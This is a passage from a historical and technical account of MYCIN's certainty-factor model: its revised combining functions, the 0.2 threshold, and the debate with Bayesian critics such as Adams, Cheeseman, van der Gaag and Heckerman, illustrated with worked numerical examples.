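Subtracting MD from MB caused trouble when a hypothesis had many supporting rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a hypothesis with eight or nine of them, each with a factor between 0.4 and 0.8. Together they raise MB to about 0.999. If one opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then applies, the certainty factor falls to

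0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

This is just below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2, so one opposing rule could cancel all the others. More support would not have helped, because MB cannot exceed 1, so the difference could not rise above 0.2 without outright proof. A hypothesis with a single supporting rule of 0.4 and no opposition would have ranked higher. The group found this counterintuitive, and it occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions.

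In about 1977, William van Melle, a member of the group, replaced the subtraction. The new function left rules of the same sign as they were and changed the result only when one factor was positive and the other negative:

- both positive: x + y − xy
- opposite signs: (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))
- both negative: x + y + xy

The vertical bars mean the size of a number without its sign. The first formula is the same as x + y(1 − x), multiplied out. For opposite signs, the new function still takes the difference between the two factors, but divides it by 1 minus the smaller of them. In the troublesome case, the result is

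(0.999 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995

The contrary evidence now barely lowers the hypothesis's certainty factor. The change has less effect when the evidence on the weaker side is slight, because the program then divides by a number close to 1. For the streptococcus hypothesis, the first three rules now give 0.34/0.9, or 0.38, instead of 0.34. With the fourth rule included, the certainty factor is now 0.64 instead of 0.58.

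The new function also behaves differently when there is strong evidence on both sides. Suppose that further opposing rules of 0.8 apply to the hypothesis that stood at 0.999. Each row of the table adds one:

| Opposing rules of 0.8 | Original function | Revised function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.001 | −0.680 |

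Under the original function, strong evidence on both sides pushes MB and MD toward 1 and their difference toward zero, so the hypothesis looks much like one with no evidence. The revised function still shows which side is stronger, but it can change abruptly. In this example, the fifth opposing rule is an ordinary one, yet it moves the factor by more than 1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The change also had a computational reason. With the new function, the program could store one certainty factor for each hypothesis instead of separate totals for belief and disbelief. It could update that factor as each rule applied, and the order of the rules did not affect the result. In the streptococcus case, combining 0.3 with −0.1 first gives 0.2/0.9, or 0.222, and adding the supporting 0.2 gives 0.378. Combining the two supporting rules first gives 0.44, and then adding the −0.1 also gives 0.378. Van der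 Gaag credits the statistician David Spiegelhalter with showing that this holds in general.

The formula also no longer needed a special case for proof. If a hypothesis is certain and an opposing rule has a factor of −0.8, the formula gives (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), which is 1. The exception is combining +1 with −1, which gives zero divided by zero. Van der Gaag points out that a correct statement of the function has to exclude this case. The 1975 requirements had left the same contradiction undefined.

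The group built the revised function into EMYCIN, a shell that contained MYCIN's reasoning program without its medical knowledge. Developers used EMYCIN to build expert systems in other fields. Heckerman's survey presents the revised version, not the 1975 one, as the certainty-factor model.

### Weak evidence and split rules

The revision did not change the way supporting rules add up, and large numbers of weak rules still produced high certainty factors:

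| Number of supporting rules | 0.05 each | 0.1 each | 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

When MYCIN translated a rule into English, it described a factor below 0.4 as "weakly suggestive evidence" and one of 0.8 or more as "strongly suggestive evidence". Twenty weakly suggestive rules of 0.1 each would therefore combine into strongly suggestive evidence for a hypothesis. Mitch Model was the first to point out to the group how quickly the totals approached 1, when he was considering certainty factors for HASP/SIAP, a signal-interpretation program.

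A high total can be justified, since twenty unrelated clues can make a strong case. But clinical signs often overlap, and the formula gives ten descriptions of one fever the same weight as ten separate findings. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests that developers in some fields could have reduced the effect with damping factors, though the group never devised any. It adds that the problem did not become serious in infectious disease, and that it did not arise in PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration, because its likelihood ratios had no upper limit. An unlimited scale keeps very strong cases distinguishable, but it does not prevent double counting, as the earlier example of "chills" and "shivering" showed.

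The way an expert divided knowledge into rules could also change the answer. In ordinary logic, a rule of the form "if A or B or C" is equivalent to the three separate rules that MYCIN's format required instead. With certainty factors the two forms differ, because an "or" takes the largest factor while separate rules add to one another. Suppose that the expert chooses a factor of 0.5:

| Observations present | One "or" rule | Three separate rules |
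|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.875 |

Carli Scott, another member of the group, found that a rule writer could get around the restriction by placing the whole "or" inside an "and" that had no other conditions. The program accepted this form and gave the answers in the middle column.

The builders noted that an expert could adjust the factors to make the two forms agree, although they doubted that anyone would or that the difference mattered much in practice. But each adjustment works only for a particular number of observations. Lowering the three separate factors to 0.206 makes them combine to 0.5 when all three observations are present, but a patient with only one of them gets 0.206. The two forms agree in every case only if the factor is 0 or 1.

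The right form depends on how the observations are related. If they are three signs of the same underlying change, the second and third may add little, and the "or" rule is more accurate. If they are separate pieces of evidence, each should increase certainty in the conclusion. MYCIN's builders usually split the rule because of a restriction on the rule format, and the program then treated the observations as separate evidence whether or not the expert had meant them that way.

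Van der Gaag found a related confusion in Shortliffe and Buchanan's formulas, which used the same symbol for two observations joined by "and" in one rule and for the combined effect of two rules with one observation each. Two rules with factors of 0.3 and 0.2 combine to 0.44, but an expert might give a different factor to a single rule that requires both observations. The method did not require these values to match, so van der Gaag introduced separate notation for the two cases.

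### The 0.2 threshold

A condition in a MYCIN rule normally failed unless its certainty factor exceeded 0.2. Shortliffe says that the group chose this threshold empirically, and it was not part of the 1975 theory.

The threshold was meant to save effort. Without it, the program would have gone on to a rule's remaining conditions even when support for the first was very weak. It might have had to work through further chains of rules and ask the physician more questions, although the rule could contribute very little. The evidence as a whole was only as certain as its weakest condition, so a first condition with a certainty of 0.1 would have limited the contribution of even a definite rule to 0.1.

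A later program by Jerry Wallis used the same idea to look ahead. Suppose a chain of three rules, with factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, leads from a fact to the program's goal. Even if the fact is certain, the goal's factor can be at most 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.196, which is below the threshold. Wallis's program could stop without asking the questions needed to establish the fact. It also had to record how thoroughly it had investigated each value, because another goal might depend on the same fact through stronger rules.

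The drawback of the threshold was a jump in the results. A rule with a factor of 0.7 and a single condition contributes nothing when the condition has a factor of 0.20, but contributes 0.147 when the condition has a factor of 0.21.

The jump could be much larger for negative conditions. MYCIN had a test for whether an organism was *not* known to have a given identity, which succeeded if the factor for that identity was 0.2 or less. The test returned "true", which the program counted as complete certainty. A rule with a factor of 0.8 and only this condition would contribute its full 0.8 when the identity's factor was 0.20, and nothing when it was 0.21.

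The threshold applied only when a rule used a hypothesis as evidence, so weak support could accumulate beforehand. Victor Yu's meningitis rules depended on this. Two of his rules with factors of 0.10 combine to 0.19, which is below the threshold, while three combine to 0.27, which is above it. With factors of 0.05, it takes five rules to pass. If Yu had written 0.11 instead of 0.10, two rules would have passed, with a combined factor of 0.208.

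Clancey described this sensitivity to the group in the 1976 exchange. He said that changing larger factors by up to 0.2 had little effect on which rules applied, provided that the factors stayed above the threshold. But an expert who changed a small factor to correct the program's behaviour might switch other rules on or off, so he could no longer judge the rule by its medical content alone. Members of the project later discussed letting individual rules set their own thresholds, but they never implemented the idea, and the threshold stayed at 0.2 throughout the program.

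## Why MYCIN's designers set probability aside

MYCIN's combining functions were approximations, and its designers knew that Bayes' theorem was exact. In the 1975 paper that introduced certainty factors, Shortliffe and Buchanan explained why they did not use the theorem. They thought that it required too many numbers and that the necessary data did not exist. One of their experts had given them a number that did not seem to behave like a probability. They also wanted rules that a physician could add, change and explain one at a time. Supporters of probability had an answer to each argument, although some came only in the 1980s.

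### Missing and unreliable data

Simple Bayes requires the frequency of each finding in each disease. Shortliffe and Buchanan doubted that hospitals could supply these frequencies. They quoted the psychologist Ward Edwards, who had written in 1972 that hospital records could hardly ever show how often one symptom accompanied one diagnosis, let alone a combination of symptoms. Old records were also a poor guide because influenza differs from one year to the next. Doctors make errors in observing symptoms and more in diagnosis, and the statistics include both. Disease categories also change, because doctors define them partly by the treatments available.

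Estimating a frequency near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 400 patients. If an organism causes one infection in fifty, a hospital would have to record about 20,000 infections to find 400 patients with it. To learn how often a second finding accompanies a first in patients with the organism, the hospital would need 400 who had both the organism and the first finding.

Edwards was one of the leading advocates of Bayes' theorem in psychology, and he was not arguing against it. He had proposed systems in which people judge the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and a computer multiplies the ratios. He also thought doctors should use statistics wherever they could obtain and trust them.

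In a 1985 conference paper, *In Defense of Probability*, Peter Cheeseman of the research institute SRI International called it a fallacy that Bayesian analysis needs vast amounts of data. He blamed the definition of probability as a frequency. Under that definition, a physician can calculate the probability of an infection only from earlier patients with the same set of symptoms, and there may be none. Cheeseman proposed treating a probability as a degree of belief, which can draw on whatever the physician knows. Wise and Henrion explain in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (2013, written in the mid-1980s) that the bets a person is willing to take reveal such a probability.

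The Leeds program for abdominal pain did significantly worse with clinicians' estimates than with frequencies from patient records. MYCIN's certainty factors also came from experts, so the same concern applies to them as to probabilities estimated by clinicians. The lack of data was a good reason to ask physicians for numbers, but it didn't settle how a program should combine them.

Shortliffe and Buchanan also argued that if the numbers are subjective estimates, even a rigorous application of Bayes' theorem will not necessarily give accurate results. That is true, but an approximate formula adds its own errors to those in the estimates.

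### The number of questions

MYCIN's rules lead from evidence to a hypothesis. The streptococcus rule specifies how strongly an organism's stain, shape and growth in chains suggest a streptococcus. Applying Bayes' theorem requires the inverse, which is how often streptococci have these features and how often other organisms do. It also requires information about how the findings are related to one another.

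The 1,000 fever patients show why these relations matter. The probability of infection is 0.31 for patients with chills and 0.25 for those with a raised white cell count. These two figures do not determine the probability for a patient with both signs, because the signs can overlap in different ways:

| Overlap of the two signs | Infected, with both | Not infected, with both | Probability of infection |
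|---|---|---|---|
| Least among the infected, greatest among the others | 40 | 180 | 0.18 |
| Conditionally independent | 48 | 36 | 0.57 |
| Greatest among the infected, none among the others | 60 | 0 | 1.00 |

The number of patients with each sign is the same in every row. In the first row, each sign raises the probability of infection above 0.10, but the two together raise it less than either does alone. An expert who knew only the two separate figures could not tell which row was correct.

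A program therefore needs either more numbers or an assumption about the overlap. Wise and Henrion show that m true-or-false statements can combine in 2ᵐ ways, and a complete description needs a probability for all but one of these combinations. The table below applies this count to one yes-or-no hypothesis and several yes-or-no findings. The second column assumes an expert writes one rule for the presence of each finding and another for its absence.

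| Findings | Certainty factors | Simple Bayes | Complete description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 21 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 40 | 41 | 2,097,151 |

Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, replied that a program's builders could ask experts for the missing numbers. Shortliffe and Buchanan answered that this would take too many questions, and they were clearly right if the description had to be complete. At one question a minute, ten findings would take 34 hours and twenty would take almost four years without a break. Many of the questions would also be about combinations of findings that no physician had ever seen.

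The argument is much weaker against simple Bayes, because in this table simple Bayes needs only one more number than certainty factors do, the prior probability. The difference grows with the number of hypotheses. With 50 possible organisms and 20 findings, simple Bayes needs 1,000 frequencies and 49 priors, whereas MYCIN's experts wrote rules only for the connections they thought worth mentioning.

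Simple Bayes requires fewer probabilities because it assumes conditional independence, which Shortliffe and Buchanan did not want to take for granted. But as Wise and Henrion point out, any method that leaves some of the numbers unspecified makes assumptions about them, at least implicitly. MYCIN's formulas combined two signs into a single answer without information about how they overlapped, so using them also meant assuming a particular kind of overlap.

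Cheeseman defended conditional independence as a starting point. He argued that if nothing is known about how two findings interact, independence is the only consistent assumption, because any other would build in information nobody has. He derived it from the principle of maximum entropy, which spreads uncertainty as evenly as the known facts allow. If later observations disagree with the program's predictions, its builders have discovered an interaction and should add it.

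Assuming that findings are independent until the data show otherwise works well when observations are plentiful. MYCIN's builders had few cases to compare with their predictions, so they could easily have missed an interaction. Their experts sometimes knew that two findings overlapped, and in those cases they did not need the assumption. The difficulty was recording the known interactions without asking the experts about all the others. Belief networks later made this possible.

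### The expert who refused 0.3

One of MYCIN's experts agreed that if an organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, the probability that it is a streptococcus is 0.7. The probability that it is not a streptococcus must then be 0.3, which made the expert uneasy. He said that the three observations were evidence for streptococcus to degree 0.7, but should not be taken as evidence against it to degree 0.3.

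An expert might say that the evidence supported a hypothesis to degree 0.7 but not agree that it supported the negation to degree 0.3, as probability would require. Shortliffe and Buchanan called this a paradox. They concluded that the expert's number differed from a probability, and that a program should collect the evidence for a hypothesis separately from the evidence against it. MYCIN therefore used separate measures of belief and disbelief.

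MYCIN's designers found philosophical support in confirmation theory. In 1950, Rudolf Carnap had distinguished three kinds of statement about evidence: that an observation confirms a hypothesis, that it confirms the hypothesis more strongly than another observation does, and that it confirms the hypothesis to some numerical degree. The expert's 0.7 is a statement of the third kind. It describes how strongly the observations support the hypothesis, which a person can state without saying how probable the hypothesis is overall.

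Carl Hempel had shown that evidence can support a claim in unexpected ways. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", which a white shoe seems to support. If equivalent claims receive equal support, the white shoe also supports the claim that all ravens are black. Bayesians usually accept this conclusion but consider the support negligible because non-black things far outnumber ravens. Other philosophers saw such puzzles as a reason to keep confirmation separate from probability. Shortliffe and Buchanan also drew on Rom Harré, who doubted that degrees of support obeyed the laws of probability.

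Cheeseman gave a simpler explanation of the streptococcus case in 1985. Any one organism is an improbable cause of an infection before the physician has seen the evidence. Suppose the prior probability of streptococcus is 0.01. The observations raise it to 0.70 and lower the probability of "not streptococcus" from 0.99 to 0.30. They therefore count heavily against "not streptococcus", even though its probability is still 0.30. In Cheeseman's view, the expert was uneasy because the designers had ignored the prior and misrepresented the evidence to him.

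The likelihood ratio expresses the expert's point within probability theory. The odds of streptococcus rise from 1 to 99 to 7 to 3, so the observations have a likelihood ratio of 231 for streptococcus and 1/231 against it. If the prior had been 0.90, a posterior of 0.70 would have meant that the observations counted against streptococcus, so the posterior alone does not show whether the evidence supports the diagnosis.

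The 1975 definition makes the same correction by giving a hypothesis and its negation equal and opposite certainty factors. The expert's objection was therefore a good reason to measure changes in belief, but it did not show that probability could not measure them.

The rejected 0.3 is also useful when a physician has to choose a treatment, because the probability that the organism is something else matters regardless of how the evidence has changed it. Wise and Henrion describe the standard argument, known as the Dutch book, that such probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the expert treats 0.7 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the organism is a streptococcus, and 0.1 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is not. An opponent could buy both tickets from him for 0.80. One of them must pay out, so the expert would lose 0.20 either way. The argument applies to levels of belief, so it applies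 to a certainty factor in the 1975 sense only if someone uses the factor as a level of belief.

### Writing and explaining rules one at a time

The designers expected MYCIN's knowledge to grow as experts discussed cases and thought of new rules. With certainty factors, an expert who adds a finding supplies one number, or two if its absence also matters. A complete probabilistic description with ten findings needs 2,047 numbers, and an eleventh finding would add 2,048 more. The physician who proposed it would have to consider it in combination with everything earlier contributors had entered.

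Separate rules also made the program easier to explain. A physician who typed WHY saw a single rule, and could judge from medical knowledge whether its conclusion was too strong. Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted each rule to make sense by itself. Physicians would have found it much harder to criticise a diagnosis calculated from thousands of joint probabilities.

Probabilities offer most of these advantages too. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, each finding has its own likelihood ratio, which a program could display next to the rule. If the findings are conditionally independent, adding one takes two numbers, however many findings there are already. In 1976, PROSPECTOR's designers attached probabilistic strengths to rules, letting an expert specify one for when the evidence was true and another for when it was false.

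MYCIN's rules also depended on one another to some extent. In his thesis, Shortliffe required experts to put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule, and called for a screening process to check whether a new rule interacted improperly with the old ones. To group evidence this way, an expert had to know which pieces depended on one another. In March 1976 William Clancey told the group that he had been wrong to assume a rule was modular just because it looked like a separate object.

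### What the designers claimed for their model

MYCIN's designers called the certainty factor model an approximation and accepted Bayes' theorem as the better method where there were enough data. They argued for certainty factors in fields like MYCIN's, where most of the knowledge was in specialists' heads.

Patrick Suppes, the philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked early on whether the model described how experts reason or prescribed how they should. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the designers answered that it did neither. Research on how experts think had influenced them, but their main goal was a program that performed well. They wanted to show that it could reach decisions as good as experts' and that both experts and ordinary physicians could follow its reasoning.

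This answer protected the model from two kinds of criticism. A psychologist could not refute it by showing that physicians combine evidence differently, and the Dutch book argument did not apply because it concerns how people ought to form beliefs. But the answer also meant that good performance on infections would show only that certainty factors were adequate for MYCIN. Someone who wanted to use them in another field would have to test them again.

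Members of the group had doubts about the model while still developing the program. In a January 1976 memo that proposed adding prior probabilities, Shortliffe made several of the criticisms that Adams published later that year. Dana Ludwig, a medical student who had studied the model as a summer research project, helped with the analysis. According to the retrospective chapter, the proposals resembled the probabilistic method that PROSPECTOR's designers were developing at about the same time.

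The proposed priors would have dealt with one of Adams's main objections, that ranking by certainty factor can put the less probable disease first. With the priors, a program could have calculated the posterior probabilities and ranked the diseases by those instead.

Buchanan also expected the model to change. In a message to the group on 27 February 1976, he wrote that he was uneasy with the certainty factor model, "which we all know needs improving". A visiting student from France had begun improving it but was not going to finish. Buchanan therefore did not want Victor Yu's meningitis rules to depend on one way of combining the numbers. He expected no difficulty converting the existing factors to a new model.

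The conversion would have been harder than he expected, because the same certainty factor can correspond to evidence of very different strength. Under the 1975 definition, a factor of 0.5 means a likelihood ratio of 3 if the prior is 0.5, but a ratio of 101 if the prior is 0.01. The group would have had to find a prior for each hypothesis and ask whether the expert had been thinking of a change from that prior.

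The program was performing well, and the group kept one number per rule. The retrospective chapter gives a reason beyond convenience. It argues that in most cases where a rule's author could be more precise, the author would know both the prior and the posterior probability and would not need a one-number method. On this view, certainty factors were for experts who could say that a finding was suggestive but not much more. The argument is reasonable for the expert, but it does not help the program, which has to treat the expert's one number as if its meaning were clear.

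### Distrust of probability elsewhere in AI

Other AI researchers had similar doubts about probability. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to build reasoning programs on formal logic, accepted that such programs would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events. But they objected to attaching a probability to every statement. They did not see how to make the probability of a general statement, such as "every patient with this infection has a fever", match how strongly people believed it. They also thought the information needed to assign the numbers was not ordinarily available.

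They tentatively suggested letting a program reason about what normally happens. Someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will normally reach the other person. The call may fail because the page is torn out or the telephone system is out of order, and nobody could list every possible obstacle. Unless the program knew of a reason the call would fail, it would conclude that the call would probably succeed, without attaching a number to "probably".

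A program that reasons with default rules cannot weigh one piece of evidence against another, which MYCIN had to do constantly. Cheeseman later argued that default reasoning forces probability into the form of logic. He wrote that instead of using the rule "all birds fly unless proved otherwise", a program should start from the statement that most birds fly and combine it with any other information about a particular bird.

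The computer scientist Peter Szolovits and the physician Stephen Pauker reviewed the main medical diagnostic programs in 1978. Fifteen years later, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, they recalled that researchers often took Bayesian probability as the norm but thought it impractical. Their 1978 paper had argued that even a small diagnostic problem would require vast numbers of joint probabilities if the findings were not independent. Assuming that everything was independent was "clearly wrong".

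PIP, a program that diagnosed a patient's present illness, linked diseases and findings in a network. Szolovits and Pauker tried to add probabilities to it by giving every item a prior probability and every link a conditional probability. The numbers constrained one another too much, and the numerical methods they tried did not find a solution.

The fever example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an expert gives infection a prior probability of 0.10, and says that chills raise it to 0.31 and that their absence lowers it to 0.027. These figures are consistent only if about 26% of the patients have chills. If the expert also says that half of them do, the average over all patients is

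0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.027 ≈ 0.17

which contradicts the prior of 0.10. Each figure may look plausible by itself, and a large network has many such combinations. PROSPECTOR had the same problem, and according to Szolovits and Pauker it needed "fudge factors" to keep the estimates from contradicting one another. This is one practical argument for a single number per rule, since an expert who supplies fewer numbers has fewer chances to be inconsistent. But the underlying beliefs may be just as inconsistent, and the program has no way to detect it.

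Wise and Henrion observed in the mid-1980s that most developers of rule-based systems had not found probability very appealing. They thought developers had chosen their methods on practical grounds, above all how much computation a method required. Many developers also believed that the choice of method made little difference to a program's conclusions, although Wise and Henrion could find no experimental tests of this. Simon Parsons, writing in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, similarly reports that in 1985 most AI researchers believed probabilistic methods needed too much data and computation for realistic applications.

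### Cheeseman's general reply

Cheeseman replied to this whole body of opinion in a 1985 paper, dismissing certainty factors and several other new methods as "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". Cheeseman argued that researchers had invented these methods to avoid difficulties that came from misunderstanding probability.

Part of the argument relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox. Suppose a number represents how plausible a statement is. The number should agree with ordinary logic when the statement is certainly true or false, and making a statement more plausible should make its negation less so. The result should not depend on the order in which the evidence is considered, the calculation should use all the relevant evidence, and equivalent problems should have the same answer. Cheeseman reports that the standard rules of probability follow from these requirements, so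 any other way of calculating with a single number for plausibility must violate at least one of them.

This result does not directly apply to certainty factors, because by definition they measure a change in plausibility rather than its level. But MYCIN also used the accumulated factors to rank hypotheses, and in that role they broke one of the requirements, because splitting an "or" rule into logically equivalent separate rules could change the answer.

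Cheeseman also answered the complaint that a single probability cannot show how much knowledge lies behind it. If a box produces decimal digits, an observer who has seen none of them gives the next digit a probability of 0.1 of being a 7. After 10,000 digits, in which each numeral has appeared 1,000 times in no noticeable order, the probability is still 0.1, but the observer expects further evidence to move it much less. A second number, the standard deviation, can record this expected movement, and after 10,000 digits it is only about 0.003. MYCIN's experts had no separate place to record their doubts about a rule, so they lowered its certainty factor. Cheeseman's approach would have kept those doubts separate, but it would have required a second number whenever the program might seek more evidence.

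Cheeseman's treatment of prior probabilities is less convincing. He wrote that an expert who has no information about the priors can give every hypothesis the same one, but those priors then depend on how the hypotheses are divided. If there are five groups of organisms, each has a prior of 0.20. If the laboratory then distinguishes ten species within one group, there are fourteen possibilities, and equal priors give that group 10/14, or 0.71. Cheeseman replied to such cases that the possibilities must correspond to real ones and that background knowledge usually leads to unequal priors. For bacteria, this means asking a specialist how common each one is.

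He added that the exact priors make little difference once there is extensive evidence. In the streptococcus example, raising the prior from 0.01 to 0.05 changes the posterior from 0.70 to 0.92. A second, conditionally independent finding with the same likelihood ratio of 231 would bring both posteriors above 0.99. The claim therefore holds when the evidence is very strong, but MYCIN often had to recommend treatment before the laboratory could supply such evidence.

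Cheeseman accepted that people estimate probabilities poorly, and had seen experts give completely different estimates on different occasions. He recommended building expert systems directly from data instead of relying on experts' estimates. This would have brought back the original problem for MYCIN, whose designers had turned to experts when they could not get the data.

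## Which probability assumptions the combining rules make

Shortliffe and Buchanan offered certainty factors as a practical alternative to Bayes' theorem, but their formula for combining several rules follows from the theorem if the evidence overlaps in a particular way. Adams derived the formula in 1976 and found that the necessary assumptions leave experts little freedom in choosing their numbers. Ten years later, Heckerman changed the definition of a certainty factor and derived MYCIN's revised formula from more familiar assumptions.

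### Deriving the formula from the 1975 definition

Adams started from his own version of the definition, in which the disbelief that remains after a supporting finding is P(e | not h) / P(e). For two supporting findings, it is

1 − MB(h, e₁ and e₂) = P(e₁ and e₂ | not h) / P(e₁ and e₂)

If the findings are independent among patients without the disease, the numerator splits into P(e₁ | not h) × P(e₂ | not h). If they are also independent in the whole population, the denominator splits into P(e₁) × P(e₂). The remaining disbelief is then

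[1 − MB(h, e₁)] × [1 − MB(h, e₂)]

This is another form of MYCIN's rule x + y(1 − x). For two findings against the disease, the same steps give the rule for combining disbelief, but the findings must be independent among patients with the disease instead of those without it.

Two signs of one disease tend to occur together in any group that includes people with and without the disease, so it is odd to assume that they are independent in the whole population. Among the 1,000 fever patients, 26% have chills and 24% have a raised white cell count. If the signs were independent, about 62 patients would have both, but 84 do.

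This affects the result. Under the 1975 definition, chills have a certainty factor of 0.23 and a raised count has a factor of 0.17. MYCIN's formula combines these into 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of infection of 0.42, but the correct factor is 0.52 and the correct probability is 0.57. Adams noted that most researchers assumed independence only within each of a complete set of exclusive groups, such as the patients with each disease, and not in the population as a whole.

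### How much room is left for a second finding

Adams used a disease with a prior probability of 1/11 to show how restrictive the assumptions could be. If two findings are independent both in the whole population and among patients with the disease, each multiplies the probability of the disease by a fixed amount:

P(h | e₁ and e₂) = P(h) × [P(h | e₁) / P(h)] × [P(h | e₂) / P(h)]

A first finding with a measure of belief of 0.7 raises the probability from 1/11 to 8/11, a factor of 8. Since no probability can exceed 1, the second finding can multiply it by at most 11/8. By itself, the second finding could therefore raise the probability only from 1/11 to 1/8, so an expert who gave the first rule 0.7 could give the second a measure of belief of at most 0.0375 (Adams printed 0.035).

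In the extreme case, where one finding proves the disease, no other independent finding can have any diagnostic value. Warner's group pointed this out in their 1961 paper on congenital heart disease.

However, this limit does not come from the same assumptions as MYCIN's rule for supporting evidence. The limit requires independence among patients with the disease, and the rule requires it among patients without the disease. If only the rule's own assumptions hold, two findings can both have a measure of belief of 0.7, as in these imaginary patients:

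| | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| With the first finding | 1,600 | 600 |
| With the second finding | 1,600 | 600 |
| With both | 101 | 9 |

Of the 110 patients with both findings, 101 have the disease, which gives a measure of belief of 0.91, the value MYCIN's formula predicts. Each finding occurs in 40% of patients with the disease, so 640 of them would have both if the findings were independent, but only 101 do. For the formula to hold here, the two findings must occur together much less often than chance among patients with the disease, even though the disease causes both.

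An expert could try to remove this peculiarity by assuming that the findings are independent among the sick, among the healthy and among everyone together. Van der Gaag (1988), in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, noted that this is possible only in trivial cases, where the hypothesis is already certain or impossible, or at least one of the findings has no bearing on it.

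Van der Gaag also found that no choice of independence assumptions fits the way MYCIN handled conflicting evidence. By definition, a body of evidence either raises the probability of a hypothesis or lowers it, so either the measure of belief or the measure of disbelief must be zero. But MYCIN built up the two measures separately, and both could be positive for the same hypothesis. According to Adams, the model departed from standard probability theory when it subtracted one measure from the other.

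### Minimum, maximum and chains under the same definition

Adams also objected to taking the minimum certainty factor when two hypotheses are joined by "and", and the maximum when they are joined by "or". Two mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot both be true, but the minimum of their measures of belief may be well above zero. The probability that one or the other of them is true should be higher than the probability of either alone, but the maximum gives only the larger of the two values.

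Adams doubted that the functions for combining a rule's conditions mattered much in MYCIN. Van der Gaag disagreed, because the program used them for every rule with more than one condition. Wise and Henrion had suggested that taking the minimum amounts to assuming the greatest possible overlap, so that the less probable condition occurs only when the more probable one does. This assumption justifies taking the minimum of probabilities, but van der Gaag showed that it is not enough to justify taking the minimum of measures of belief.

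*E. coli*, for example, belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, so an organism that meets both descriptions is an *E. coli*. If a finding raises the probability of *E. coli* from 0.10 to 0.50 and that of the whole family from 0.50 to 0.60, the measures of belief are 0.44 and 0.20. The correct value for "both" is 0.44, but the minimum rule gives 0.20. Van der Gaag thought that no natural set of assumptions would make the minimum and maximum rules consistent with the 1975 definition.

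The rule for chains is slightly easier to justify. Van der Gaag proved that multiplying the factors along a chain is correct if all patients with the disease have the intermediate condition and all patients with that condition have the original finding. Adams wrote that it is not correct under any natural assumptions, including these. For example, suppose that of 1,000 patients, 500 have the finding, 200 of these have the intermediate condition, and 100 of those have the disease. The measure of belief is 0.25 for the first step and 0.444 for the second, and their product is 0.111. The finding raises the probability of the disease from 0.10 to 0.20, which also gives a measure of belief of 0.111.

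Such chains are rare in medicine, since few diseases produce a given sign in every patient. They describe a program that can only narrow its list of possible diagnoses and never add new ones.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

The 1975 definition has another defect, described earlier: a physician who uses it to revise a probability step by step can get 0.41 or 0.76, depending on the order of the evidence. Heckerman therefore gave up the definition and treated Shortliffe and Buchanan's requirements as axioms. The order and grouping of the evidence must not matter. A factor of zero must change nothing, equal and opposite factors must cancel, and the stronger of two findings must remain stronger after each is combined with the same third finding. Heckerman also stated an assumption that Shortliffe and Buchanan had left implicit, that a finding has the same effect whatever else is already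 known.

To meet these requirements, each finding has to move belief by a fixed distance on some scale, wherever belief starts. Probability is unsuitable because a probability of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. The logarithm of the odds has no upper or lower limit. On that scale, the distance between the prior and the posterior is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and successive distances add up. Heckerman converted the distance to a number between −1 and +1.

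There are many ways to do the conversion, and Heckerman showed that one of them gives MYCIN's revised formula exactly. If L is the likelihood ratio,

- CF = (L − 1) / L when L is at least 1
- CF = L − 1 when L is below 1

For two supporting findings with factors x and y, the derivation takes three lines:

1 − x = 1/L₁ and 1 − y = 1/L₂

1 − CF(combined) = 1/(L₁ × L₂) = (1 − x)(1 − y)

CF(combined) = x + y − xy

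The second line uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which the likelihood ratios of conditionally independent findings multiply. In the fever example, chills have a ratio of 4 and a certainty factor of 0.75, and a raised count has a ratio of 3 and a factor of 0.67. MYCIN's formula combines the two factors into 0.917, or 11/12. This corresponds to a ratio of 12, which gives the correct probability of 0.57.

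The formula for conflicting evidence follows in the same way. In the case that led van Melle to revise the program, the supporting rules had a combined factor of 0.999, which is a likelihood ratio of 1,000. An opposing rule of −0.8 has a ratio of 0.2. The product is 200, which corresponds to a factor of 199/200, or 0.995, the same result as van Melle's formula. After four such opposing rules the ratio is 1.6, and after five it is 0.32, so the fifth rule divides the ratio by five, as each earlier one did. The factor drops suddenly from 0.375 to −0.680 because of the way the scale represents that change. Van Melle revised the program for practical reasons, and the revision brought it closer to Bayes' theorem than the 1975 version.

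The new definition does not correct the numbers experts had already given for MYCIN's rules, so a program could combine them by an exact formula and still be badly wrong. In the streptococcus example, the likelihood ratio of 231 becomes a certainty factor of 0.996 under the new definition. The expert's 0.7 would mean a ratio of only 3.3, which would raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.03 instead of 0.70.

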